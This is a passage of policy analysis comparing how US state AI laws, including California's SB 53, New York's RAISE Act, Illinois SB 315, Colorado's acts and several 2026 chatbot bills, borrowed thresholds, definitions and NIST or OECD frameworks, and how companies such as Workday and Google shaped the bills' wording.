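The order set this figure as a stopgap until the Commerce Department could define its own technical conditions and update them regularly. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, but California legislators had already used the figure in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed.

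SB 1047 added a cost test. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill covered a model above 10^26 operations only if the computing cost more than $100 million. It set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning (further training) a model that was already covered. From 2027, a new state office would have set the main computing threshold.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, kept its threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53 but dropped the cost test, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted in July 2025. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning differently. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), total compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for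 the first run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first stayed closer to SB 1047, with both the compute threshold and a $100 million cost test. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended. According to IAPP's *The New Frontier*, the amendment became law in March 2026 and settled most of New York's differences with California over definitions, obligations and penalties. New York thus moved from the SB 1047 model to that of California's enacted law. Illinois legislators then used the same compute threshold in their frontier law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026.

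The wording around the number confirms that it came from the executive order, because California's drafters kept the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations." The EU AI Act's computing threshold is lower, at 10^25, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out, and it counts only floating-point operations.

SB 53's definition of a foundation model, by contrast, seems to have come from Europe. It covers a model trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks." The European Parliament used nearly the same phrases in its June 2023 proposed amendments to the AI Act, including "distinctive" where most people would write "distinct." EU negotiators later dropped that definition, and the final Act refers to "distinct tasks," so a search limited to enacted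 laws would not find the European source. California's law kept "distinctive," and the Illinois General Assembly repeated it in SB 315.

Whether the 10^26 threshold still covers the right models is a separate dispute. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that the law should define frontier AI differently.

### The three frontier laws compared

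Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, writes that SB 53 has "inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois." Even so, the three laws differ in important details:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Same threshold | Same threshold |
| Published safety framework | Required of large developers | Required of large developers | Required of large developers from 2028 |
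| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Annual, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |

The three laws share most of their scope. California places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York exempts universities engaged in research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The territorial limit may help New York in court, because the Constitution restricts how far a state can regulate commerce outside its borders.

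The safety frameworks are the closest match. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, the shared requirement is that large developers write, implement and publish technical and organizational protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Developers choose most of the protocols themselves. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

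The incident deadlines differ most. A developer that learns of a serious incident normally has three days to report it in Illinois and 15 days in California. Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law?* notes that California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when the public is in imminent danger, and Illinois does the same when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that must report the same incident in several states will probably meet the shortest deadline, so the extra time in California may make little difference.

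Illinois drafters seem to have borrowed from both the California and New York laws. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the threshold of death or serious injury to "more than 50" people. Like California's law, it requires incident reports to go to the state's emergency management agency. Its 72-hour reporting deadline matches New York's. So do its maximum penalties, which a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft lists as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The deadline alone would be weak evidence of borrowing, since 72 hours is a common choice. The GDPR, for example, gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach.

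### What matching clauses can prove

Matching clauses are good evidence of copying when the dates fit and the wording is too unusual for coincidence. Illinois's SB 3261 is an even clearer case than SB 315. California's SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier," may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. The next finding cites a report commissioned by California's governor, and the one after that begins "It is the intent of the Legislature to create more transparency." SB 3261 repeats the first and third findings almost word for word, changing "Legislature" to "General Assembly," and omits the second. Whoever drafted it almost certainly worked from California's text, directly or through a copy.

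Evidence that one law's text was copied from another's doesn't show why legislators copied it. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three enacted laws as what "appears to be an intentionally coordinated set." The texts are consistent with that, but they would look much the same if Illinois legislators had copied California's law only because they admired it. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms that the state's law is "modeled after" California's and New York's, but not why legislators chose those models. The motive is clearer for New York, where KPMG reports that negotiators designed the amendment to align with many of California's provisions.

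Shared wording also doesn't show that laws work the same way in practice. Colorado's definition of AI was never tested in practice under the 2024 act, because legislators replaced the act before its main duties took effect. Illinois's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Even then, the same sentence could lead to detailed safety frameworks in one state and vague ones in another, depending on how strictly each attorney general enforces it.

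### Should states share a definition?

The main argument for sharing definitions is easier compliance. If Colorado and Texas define an AI system identically, a company selling software in both can decide once whether its product qualifies. Lawyers can also use one state's court decisions to predict how another state's courts will read the definition. Industry groups have asked for shared definitions, and BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, has recommended the OECD's. The frontier laws already show some of this benefit, since Crowell & Moring describes a voluntary governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements.

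The savings are limited because the company still has to check whether its product is "high-risk" in each state, and those tests vary more than the definition of AI does. In slides for Colorado legislators, Kaminski treated harmonization as a policy choice with benefits and problems, and advised them to start from the harms they wanted to address.

A definition written for one purpose may serve another badly. The OECD wrote its definition for voluntary principles and stated that the definition "does not address the issue of liability and responsibility." Sun and colleagues argue that its ambiguities matter more once a legislature uses it to assign legal duties. Their main concern is the line between a model, which consists mainly of trained parameters, and a system, which also includes parts such as the user interface. In China, a court convicted the developers of a chatbot app called AlienChat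 of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because parts of the system they had built led the model to produce the material.

SB 53 blurs the line between AI systems and models by using the OECD's description of a "system" to define a "model." This probably does little harm, because the computing threshold determines which models the law covers. The same is true in Illinois, where SB 315 takes its definition of AI from the state's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act. The mismatch would matter more in a law that gave different duties to the company that trained a model and the company that built a product with it.

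Garcia suggests that legislators sometimes avoid defining AI. A ban on discrimination in hiring can apply whether a decision comes from a neural network, a spreadsheet or a prejudiced manager, and it needs no revision when the technology changes. This option is less useful for frontier laws, because they impose duties on developers who train a particular kind of model, even if no one has been harmed.

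## Principles and risk frameworks: from the OECD, the White House and NIST into state and local rules

A definition settles which systems a law covers, but not what anybody has to do about them. For that, drafters of state and local AI rules often turn to principles and risk frameworks that bind neither companies nor states. Four of these texts come up repeatedly:

| Source | Date | Main parts | Wording to look for |
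|---|---|---|---|
| OECD values | 2019, revised 2024 | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; accountability | "Inclusive growth" |
| White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | October 2022 | Safe and effective systems; algorithmic discrimination protections; data privacy; notice and explanation; human alternatives, consideration and fallback | "Safe and effective," "fallback" |
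| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Govern, map, measure, manage | The four verbs together |
| Federal budget office memo on agency AI | March 2024 | Safety-impacting AI; rights-impacting AI | Both hyphenated terms |

The OECD's five values come from the same recommendation as its definition of an AI system. The 2024 revision kept all five but changed some of the text under them, adding, for example, that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. A state policy that lists only the five headings would look much the same whichever version its drafter had read.

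The Blueprint, which also had no legal force, describes what people can expect from automated systems. Palissery (2024) summarizes its principles in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Virginia legislators. "Notice and explanation," for instance, means people should know when an automated system made a decision about them and why. The last principle is that people should be able to opt out and deal with a human instead.

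NIST's framework describes a four-part process. An organization sets policies and assigns responsibility (govern), works out what a system is for and whom it could affect (map), tests it and tracks its risks (measure), and decides which risks to deal with first (manage). The framework also lists characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as being safe, explainable and fair. Each organization decides how much risk to accept. Palissery notes that the framework has no templates for putting it into practice.

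The memo resulted from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which told federal agencies to work NIST's framework into their guidelines and told the Office of Management and Budget to write rules for agencies' own AI. The memo set requirements for safety-impacting AI, which could include software that controls a dam, and rights-impacting AI, which could include software that screens applicants for benefits. Agencies had to assess the likely effects of both kinds, test them in realistic conditions and keep monitoring them. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to look for discrimination, consult affected communities and let people opt out.

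### Copying the words or only the headings

New York legislators came close to copying the whole Blueprint. Their New York Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights, introduced in 2023, covers all five principles but divides them into eight rights. The bill often replaces the Blueprint's "should" with "shall" or "must," which turns advice into an obligation. It did not pass, and legislators filed it again in 2025.

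California's legislature endorsed the same principles in a 2023 resolution, SCR 17, which committed lawmakers to considering them in future legislation. Such a resolution expresses an opinion and puts no duties on companies. A 2023 Connecticut law required a working group to assess the Blueprint and advise whether the state should adopt its own version.

Borrowed headings leave drafters more freedom. Governor Newsom's September 2023 order on generative AI told California agencies to write guidelines for purchasing and use that build on the Blueprint and NIST's framework. The guidelines had to address safety, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy and notice, which are four of the Blueprint's five subjects, in the same sequence. The list omitted the human alternative. The agencies still had to decide what to require under each heading.

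The OECD's values reached many states through insurance regulators. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, drew on them for its own AI principles in 2020. It kept accountability, transparency, security and safety but dropped "inclusive growth" and added compliance with the law, a sensible change for officials who enforce insurance law. In December 2023 the association published a model bulletin for insurers that cites these principles, and roughly two dozen states have issued versions of it.

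Lists of principles are hard to trace unless the drafter names a source. Vermont's AI task force proposed a code of ethics in 2020 that included transparency, fairness and accountability. Palissery reports that the task force took its list from the European Union's ethics code, though all three principles also appear among the OECD's values.

A shared title is even weaker evidence of copying, because politicians with little interest in Biden's version also found the name useful. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an "AI bill of rights" in December 2025, but one of its main subjects was parental control over children's chatbots, and the Blueprint has no such principle.

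### Citing NIST in place of copying it

Colorado's 2024 act required companies that used high-risk systems to run a risk-management program that was reasonable in light of the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, the latest version of NIST's framework, or an equivalent. Whether a program was reasonable also depended on the company's size and the sensitivity of its data.

The legal defense required more under the text that the Colorado General Assembly passed. A company had to discover and fix a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review, and it also had to comply with a recognized framework. A company relying on NIST apparently had to follow the ISO standard too, because the defense clause joins the two with "and," while the risk program clause uses "or." This may have been a drafting error.

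Texas legislators seem to have reworked Colorado's defense for their own law, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) lists feedback, adversarial testing and internal review in the same order as Colorado's law, but adds state agency guidelines before internal review. It applies the NIST condition only to internal review, so a company that discovers its violation through adversarial testing can use the defense without following any framework.

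The Texas condition is also looser. A company needs only "substantial" compliance with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion to the main framework, or with another recognized framework. The defense doesn't require the company to fix the violation, although a separate section gives companies 60 days to do so before the attorney general can sue. Colorado's law gave companies a much stronger reason to adopt a framework before anything went wrong, so it would be misleading to describe both states simply as protecting companies that follow NIST.

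Virginia's HB 747, a 2024 bill that failed, would have required companies using high-risk systems to have policies at least as stringent as NIST's framework, according to Palissery. That would have been hard to enforce because the framework lets organizations set their own tolerance for risk, so two companies could both follow it and accept very different risks. The bill's sponsor, Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, carried a successor that passed in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

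A legislature that cites a NIST document also has to decide whether later revisions will apply. Texas refers to the "most recent version" and Colorado to the "latest version," so both adopt revisions automatically. The insurance commissioners' bulletin instead cites "Version 1.0," the 2023 text, as an example of a framework insurers may use, which leaves them free to choose something newer. Where a law mentions no version, courts may well read it as referring to the version that existed when the law was passed, as they often do with references to statutes.

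A law that follows later versions of a framework stays current without another vote, but some state courts have objected when legislatures tied binding rules to future decisions by outside bodies. The Colorado and Texas provisions are probably safer from this objection than most because companies could choose other frameworks, and in Texas they don't have to use the defense.

### San José's review

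Officials in San José, California, used NIST's framework to check rules they already had. The city was reviewing all its technology purchases, assessing the impact of riskier systems and publishing a register of algorithms that affect residents. In a review apparently written in 2023, it graded these practices against each of the framework's 72 detailed items. A grade of 1 meant the city had done nothing yet, 2 meant early progress, 3 a fully working practice, and 4 a fully working practice that was constantly improving.

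The averages were 2.8 for map, 2.3 for govern, 2.3 for manage and 1.7 for measure. The last score is partly misleading because many of the items under "measure" concern how developers build AI models, and San José buys most of its AI from vendors. A low grade could mean that the city had neglected something or that the item hardly applied. The city also graded itself, so another city's officials might have scored the same practices differently.

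The review still found that San José had no formal citywide AI policy, too little staff training and no formal way for people using AI systems to report problems. The city also lacked full procedures for testing systems under stress, detecting when their performance had drifted and taking them out of service. Officials planned to draft a citywide policy and look for an outside partner to help evaluate systems already in use. The policy later became a model for other governments.

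The review suggests that the framework can be useful even when nobody copies it, though San José already had staff who could apply it. A small town without a technology department might be able to complete very few of the items.

Even San José found the exercise "overly tedious and time-consuming." Officials told NIST that they gave some items virtually the same ratings and comments because the items were so similar. They thought others were too vague or could be met only by a very mature program, and they suggested a shorter list.

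Those complaints also matter for the legal defenses. NIST set no passing grade, and San José's report notes that NIST doesn't expect perfection on every item. It is unclear whether a company with San José's scores would be "in compliance" under Colorado's 2024 act or in "substantial" compliance in Texas. Courts would have to decide, using a document NIST wrote to help organizations improve.

Cities in Texas can still conduct reviews like San José's. But if a city found a gap in its rules for private companies, it could not fill it with an ordinance, because the law that created the state's NIST defense also overrides local ordinances and regulations on the use of AI.

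### What happened when federal policy changed

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in April the budget office replaced the 2024 memo with M-25-21. The new memo merged safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI into a single category, "high-impact AI." It kept impact assessments, testing before use and human oversight but dropped the separate duties on equity and discrimination. The Blueprint had no legal force, and it disappeared from the White House website when the administration changed.

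None of this changed the wording that states had already copied. New York legislators could refile their bill in 2025 with the Blueprint's principles intact, because the bill didn't depend on the Blueprint remaining federal policy. Copied wording remains even if its source disappears, but it also doesn't reflect later improvements to the source.

Documents that only pointed to federal policy fared worse. Odelberg's *Artificial Intelligence Handbook for Local Government*, a University of Michigan guide from September 2024, directed local officials to Biden's order and a draft of the budget office memo. The office had issued the final memo in March, so the guide was six months behind even before the administration changed. Odelberg warned readers to treat the guide as a snapshot. Much of its advice didn't depend on the order or the memo, because it drew on recommendations from more than 15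 city, state and national governments.

Palissery's report, published in November 2024, had a similar problem. It warned that companies' internal AI policies were a weak protection for consumers because companies could change them whenever their priorities changed. Within five months, the new administration had revoked the order and replaced the memo that the report summarized at length.

Colorado legislators did update their text when they replaced the 2024 act, but apparently not because NIST's framework had changed. A working group set up by Governor Jared Polis proposed the new version in March 2026, and legislators adopted it almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Polis signed it on May 14 (CBS News, 2026).

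The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the old act's risk-management program and legal defense, and doesn't mention NIST. It generally gives companies 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible. The old act's duties were due to begin on June 30, 2026, and the new act applies from January 1, 2027. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the attorney general said he would not enforce the old act that summer, so Colorado's NIST defense seems never to have been tested.

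NIST's framework has survived, but its future wording is uncertain. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing the diversity references would affect the "govern" function, which tells organizations to prioritize diversity and inclusion when managing AI risks. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a March guide from the compliance vendor RiskTemplate, predicted that the four functions would remain and noted that NIST had not yet published a complete new version.

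The main purpose of Colorado's old act was to prevent discrimination by AI systems, but the defense it offered companies depended on the latest version of NIST's framework. If federal officials at NIST had removed the diversity provisions while the defense was in force, companies relying on the framework could have dropped those practices without any vote in Colorado. The change might have been small, because the state's other duties on discrimination would have remained.

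Even the framework's name may change. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," although legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. NIST's main AI page, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. Texas law cites NIST's Generative AI Profile by its full title, which includes "Artificial Intelligence." If NIST reissued the document under a new title, a court would probably treat it as the most recent version, but a company might have to argue for that reading.

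### Do principles spread because they ask for little?

The skeptical view is that officials adopt principles easily because principles leave the difficult questions open. Almost everyone can support accountability, but it is much harder to agree on who pays for an audit, who can sue and how large the fines should be. If this view is right, many states will adopt the same headings but far fewer will turn them into enforceable duties.

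The cases here mostly fit that prediction. California's legislature endorsed the Blueprint in a resolution, but New York's did not pass a bill that would have made it binding. Virginia's attempts to require risk management failed, and Colorado repealed its requirement before anyone enforced it. NIST's framework remains in Texas law as a way for companies to avoid liability. But these are only a few cases, and each bill had other provisions that could have caused its defeat.

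Supporters of principles reply that agreement on basic ideas makes later laws easier to write, and privacy law gives them a good precedent. A federal advisory committee proposed a short code of fair information practices in 1973, and Congress put many of its ideas into the Privacy Act of 1974. But that act mainly binds federal agencies, and Congress did not pass a general equivalent for private companies in the following decades.

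Colorado's 2026 law gives the reply some support. Companies must tell people when AI will materially influence an important decision about them. After an adverse decision, they must explain the system's role, let people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. These duties closely resemble the Blueprint's principles on notice, explanation and human alternatives. The Blueprint may have helped make such duties familiar, but legislators had older models too. The law lets lenders meet its notice requirements with notices they already send under federal credit laws, which long predate the Blueprint.

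Principles have probably had more practical effect on governments' own use of AI than on private companies' use, because internal rules need less political agreement than laws regulating companies. Virginia's technology agency, for example, now requires the state's AI systems to have the characteristics on NIST's trustworthiness list, and it published that standard without waiting for the legislature. But a written requirement doesn't show that agencies test their systems carefully.

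## Who supplied the wording: reporting and drafting records

A bill carries its sponsor's name even when a lobbyist, an advocacy group or a legislator in another state wrote the text. In Wisconsin, one email showed who wrote the campus speech bill and who asked for it. Such emails rarely become public, so reporters usually have to combine several kinds of records, all of which have gaps.

A leaked draft is among the best evidence of who supplied a bill's wording, because a reporter can compare it with the bill and sometimes learn who received it. Testimony and press releases show only as much of a company's involvement as the company wants known. Lobbying disclosures typically show which companies paid lobbyists to work on a bill, but seldom which words they asked for. Metadata, the information stored with a file, can include the name of the person or firm that created a document. If a legislator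 circulates a draft whose author field lists a trade association's lawyer, the lawyer probably typed it. But the field can also list somebody who created an old file that others reused, and metadata usually can't identify the source once the legislature's own staff have put the text into official form.

A company's official position can also be misleading. According to The Markup's *Google Wasn't Against This Privacy Bill Officially* (2025), Google organized opposition behind the scenes to AB 566, a California bill on browser privacy settings, without formally opposing it. A researcher who relied on the list of official opponents would have missed Google. Many AI templates begin in California, where such activity is especially hard to check because, according to San Francisco Public Press, state law shields lawmakers' correspondence from the public.

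### The working group behind the high-risk bills

Some matching text has a public explanation. Connecticut senator James Maroney, who sponsored SB 2, was earlier the lead sponsor of a state privacy law that many other states copied. The Record describes that law as industry-friendly and attributes part of its spread to a "multi-state working group" of legislators that Maroney led. Maroney then used the group to coordinate AI bills. Colorado senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored his state's 2024 AI Act, also took part.

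Connecticut legislators introduced SB 2 on February 7, 2024. Colorado's SB 205 followed on April 10 with the same basic design, requiring developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado legislature passed it within a month, which would be very fast for a long, technical bill unless someone had already worked on it. The group's existence doesn't show who wrote any particular clause, but it means the two bills could have ended up similar without a company sending the same text to both states.

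Connecticut's Senate passed versions of the state's own bill, SB 2, in 2024 and 2025, but Governor Ned Lamont objected and the House never voted on either. In 2026 the state enacted AI rules, including rules for companion chatbots. The rules also require employers to disclose whether AI contributed to certain mass layoffs, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

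Virginia's HB 2094 got further. The legislature approved it in February 2025, but Governor Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, according to LexisNexis' *States Passing Laws to Prevent AI Discrimination in Workplace* (2025). Youngkin argued that its rigid framework would be especially hard on startups and small firms. Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback* (2025) quotes the bill's sponsor, Delegate Maldonado, who told reporters that September, "I'm not intimidated, but we also have to be practical." The article found legislators in several states still trying to pass hiring rules, although some of their bills had become narrower.

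Colorado's act was the main template for this family of bills. The news service MLex reported that in 2025, legislators in at least 20 other states proposed comprehensive bills on high-risk AI modeled on the act. Many, including bills in Maryland and New Mexico, stalled after the technology industry opposed them. The act was not yet in force, so these legislators could not have learned from its results. They may have learned from the debate over it, or valued a text that had already passed.

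Colorado legislators delayed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. They replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, but drafters in some 20 states had already worked from it.

The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a change that DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) identifies as central. It also drops impact assessments and regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law applies when such technology "materially influences" an important decision. A Massachusetts bill had used nearly the same phrase, but the phrase is ordinary legal language, so the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing.

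Even the authorship of this well-publicized law is a little unclear. Goodwin credits the changes to the report of a bipartisan legislative committee, while another law firm, Shook, Hardy & Bacon, credits the governor's working group. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* lists Senator Rodriguez, who carried the original act, among the sponsors of its replacement.

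Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law beyond its scheduled start on January 1, 2027. The attorney general proposed rules under the law in August and took comments until October 26.

### Workday's model bill

The Workday investigation began with a document. In early 2024 The Record obtained a draft of the company's model bill, marked confidential, and compared it with bills in six states. Legislators in New York and Washington had introduced theirs on January 8, those in Connecticut and Rhode Island on February 7, and those in Illinois and California on February 8 and 15. (The later ACLU and Brown text comparison found large amounts of the model's wording in five of the six.)

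The Record then looked for evidence of contact between the company and the sponsors. Chandler Morse, a Workday vice president, had told Maryland legislators in October 2023 that the company was in "active" discussions in at least five state capitals. In California, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release announcing her bill quoted Morse as "pleased to have contributed to its development." Representative Clyde Shavers of Washington said Workday and other technology companies had collaborated on the Washington bill, and that a California legislator with a Workday-backed bill had also discussed it with him. Maroney confirmed receiving the model from Workday.

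This evidence is strong for California, Connecticut and Washington. It is weaker for Illinois and Rhode Island, where Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance. The matching text doesn't contradict that statement, because a Rhode Island drafter could have copied the New York or Washington bill, which had been public for a month, or received the model from a legislator elsewhere. Workday presented its ideas to Maroney's working group on March 1, after legislators had introduced all six bills, so the presentation can't explain their original wording.

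Critics focused on the "controlling factor" line. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it "a loophole that swallows the entire law." An employer could say that a manager always made the final choice, and without an independent audit, outsiders could not easily check. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, added that such an employer would not have to tell workers it was using the tool.

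Workday replied by defending impact assessments as a "tried and tested tool" and pointed out that California's bill put the attorney general and the state's Civil Rights Department in charge of compliance. It also said the law should distinguish between decisions that AI controls and those in which an informed person uses its output but remains accountable. That distinction is reasonable in principle, because a person who really reviews each application reduces some of the risk. But software can determine the result without formally making the decision, which is also the problem with the Maryland bill's "principal basis" test.

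Workday had a commercial interest in where legislators drew that line. Laufer, a policy manager at Workday, told state legislators in an August 2024 slide presentation that the company's platform processed nearly one in four U.S. job applications (Laufer, 2024). Workday was also defending a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, who alleges that its software discriminated by race, age and disability in rejecting more than 100 applications. Workday says the suit has no merit.

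Later lists of "Workday bills" are longer than The Record's. CWA, the communications workers' union, counts bills in at least 11 states, including Colorado and Virginia. Such lists are a useful starting point, but bills that share the label can differ in important ways. Colorado's 2024 act, for instance, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision, the kind of broader test that Workday's critics wanted.

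### The chatbot bills of 2026 and Google's role

The chatbot bills spread faster than the hiring bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states in early 2026, 53 percent from Democrats and 46 percent from Republicans. The bills defined chatbots in eleven ways.

They included the six that Transformer compared with Oregon's in March. Five of the six exempted chatbots inside another service. That exemption could cover popular products from Google and Meta, which put chatbots inside their search, email and messaging services. The strictest of the six left enforcement entirely to the attorney general.

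Transformer's evidence about who wrote these provisions was circumstantial. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing on March 18. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered questions about the company's role in the drafting. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen a model bill but said that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when working with lawmakers on individual provisions. If drafters in several states accepted the same suggestions, their bills would be similar even without a complete model bill.

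In September, NPR reported that Google was drafting chatbot laws around the country. It found that many state bills had heavy input from the technology industry, and that some already enacted exempt a majority of the most popular chatbots. It also named California's SB 243, not Oregon's law, as the main model for several of the bills.

### Tracing the chatbot bills to their sources

Nebraska's drafters could not have copied LB 1185 from Oregon's SB 1546 unless they saw the Oregon bill before its introduction. LB 1185 had its first reading on January 21, 2026. Oregon legislators introduced SB 1546 on February 2, according to the timeline in LegiPlex's *Oregon Senate Bill SB1546* (2026).

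Nebraska's drafters could have copied California's 2025 law, and the wording suggests that they did. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis of SB 243 (2025), an operator (the company offering the chatbot) must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human." Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) has the same test in the same words. Both texts also require operators to "institute reasonable measures to prevent" sexual content for minors, while Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* requires them to "use reasonable measures to ensure" that the chatbot does not produce it.

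An exemption is even better evidence of copying. California's *SB243* excludes a device that "functions as a speaker and voice command interface," but only if it neither sustains a relationship with the user nor produces output likely to provoke an emotional response. Nebraska's bill repeats the unusual phrase but drops both conditions, so it would exempt a voice assistant that acts as a companion. The borrowed words also don't fit the grammar of Nebraska's list, which excludes any program that "is any of the following" and then continues with "Functions as a speaker."

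One clause in Nebraska's bill seems to come from a part of California's SB 243 that never became law. An early version of SB 243 would have made operators prevent chatbots from giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals," a technique that slot machines also use to keep people playing. California legislators removed the clause, but Nebraska's bill has a similar ban for minors that uses the same three words. Someone who compared only enacted laws would miss this connection, as well as the European draft behind SB 53's "distinctive tasks."

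Nebraska took its definition of the product from a source other than California. California covers "companion" chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, while Nebraska covers any public "software application, web interface, or computer program" that primarily simulates human conversation. A 2025 Maine law on chatbots in commerce uses nearly the same list and description as Nebraska, so that law, or an earlier text it drew on, is a likely source.

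Oregon's drafters probably combined sources too. The Future of Privacy Forum traces definitions based on a chatbot's behavior, such as whether it remembers the user between sessions, to a 2025 New York law. Oregon uses this kind of definition, but it closely follows California in requiring that minors be reminded, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the output is artificial.

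The evidence therefore better supports NPR's account that the bills derive from California's law, at least for the duties on operators. Transformer was right that the bills resemble Oregon's law, but at least Nebraska's seems to share a source with Oregon's law rather than derive from it. Nebraska's drafters appear to have taken duties from California's law, which lets injured people sue, and left out that right. They did not take Oregon's law and remove the right to sue.

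Nebraska's text then became a template itself. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Idaho's law "closely follows Nebraska's model." Idaho's bill passed in early April, and Nebraska's provisions became law in LB 525 on April 14, so a researcher who ordered the laws by date of enactment might conclude that Nebraska copied Idaho. A table from WashU Law shows that the two acts have essentially the same title and take effect on July 1, 2027. Tobey and colleagues find the broad phrase "simulates human conversation and interaction" in the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska.

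LB 1185 contains two mistakes that could help identify other bills copied from it. The bill defines a "conversational artificial intelligence service," but its disclosure section refers to a "system." Near the end, the bill's own name appears without the word "Safety." A bill written independently would be unlikely to contain both mistakes.

### What the differences do

The table compares the two possible parents with Nebraska's bill as introduced. The enacted version, in LB 525, kept the broad scope.

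| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Nebraska LB 1185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Those that behave like companions | Any public service that primarily simulates conversation, with six exclusions |
| When the rules for minors apply | The operator knows the user is a minor | The operator has reason to believe so (bill as introduced) | The operator has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty," and the user has an account |
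| Who can enforce the law in court | Injured people | Users | Attorney general only |

Nebraska's definition looks the broadest, but its exclusions narrow it considerably. It leaves out features within other products, chatbots on a "narrow and discrete topic," and chatbots designed and marketed mainly for business use. California also excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, as Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* explains. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) describes Oregon's scope as narrower than California's, with more carve-outs.

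How sure an operator must be of a user's age can matter as much as a bill's scope. If a user mentions a seventh-grade science test, an operator in Oregon would probably have reason to believe that the user is a minor, but one in Nebraska could argue that it was not reasonably certain, since a parent or teacher might write the same thing. The Nebraska bill also gives its special protections only to "minor account holders," so a 13-year-old who used a chatbot without logging in would not get them, even if the operator was sure of the child's age. Transformer identified the same limit in Arizona's bill.

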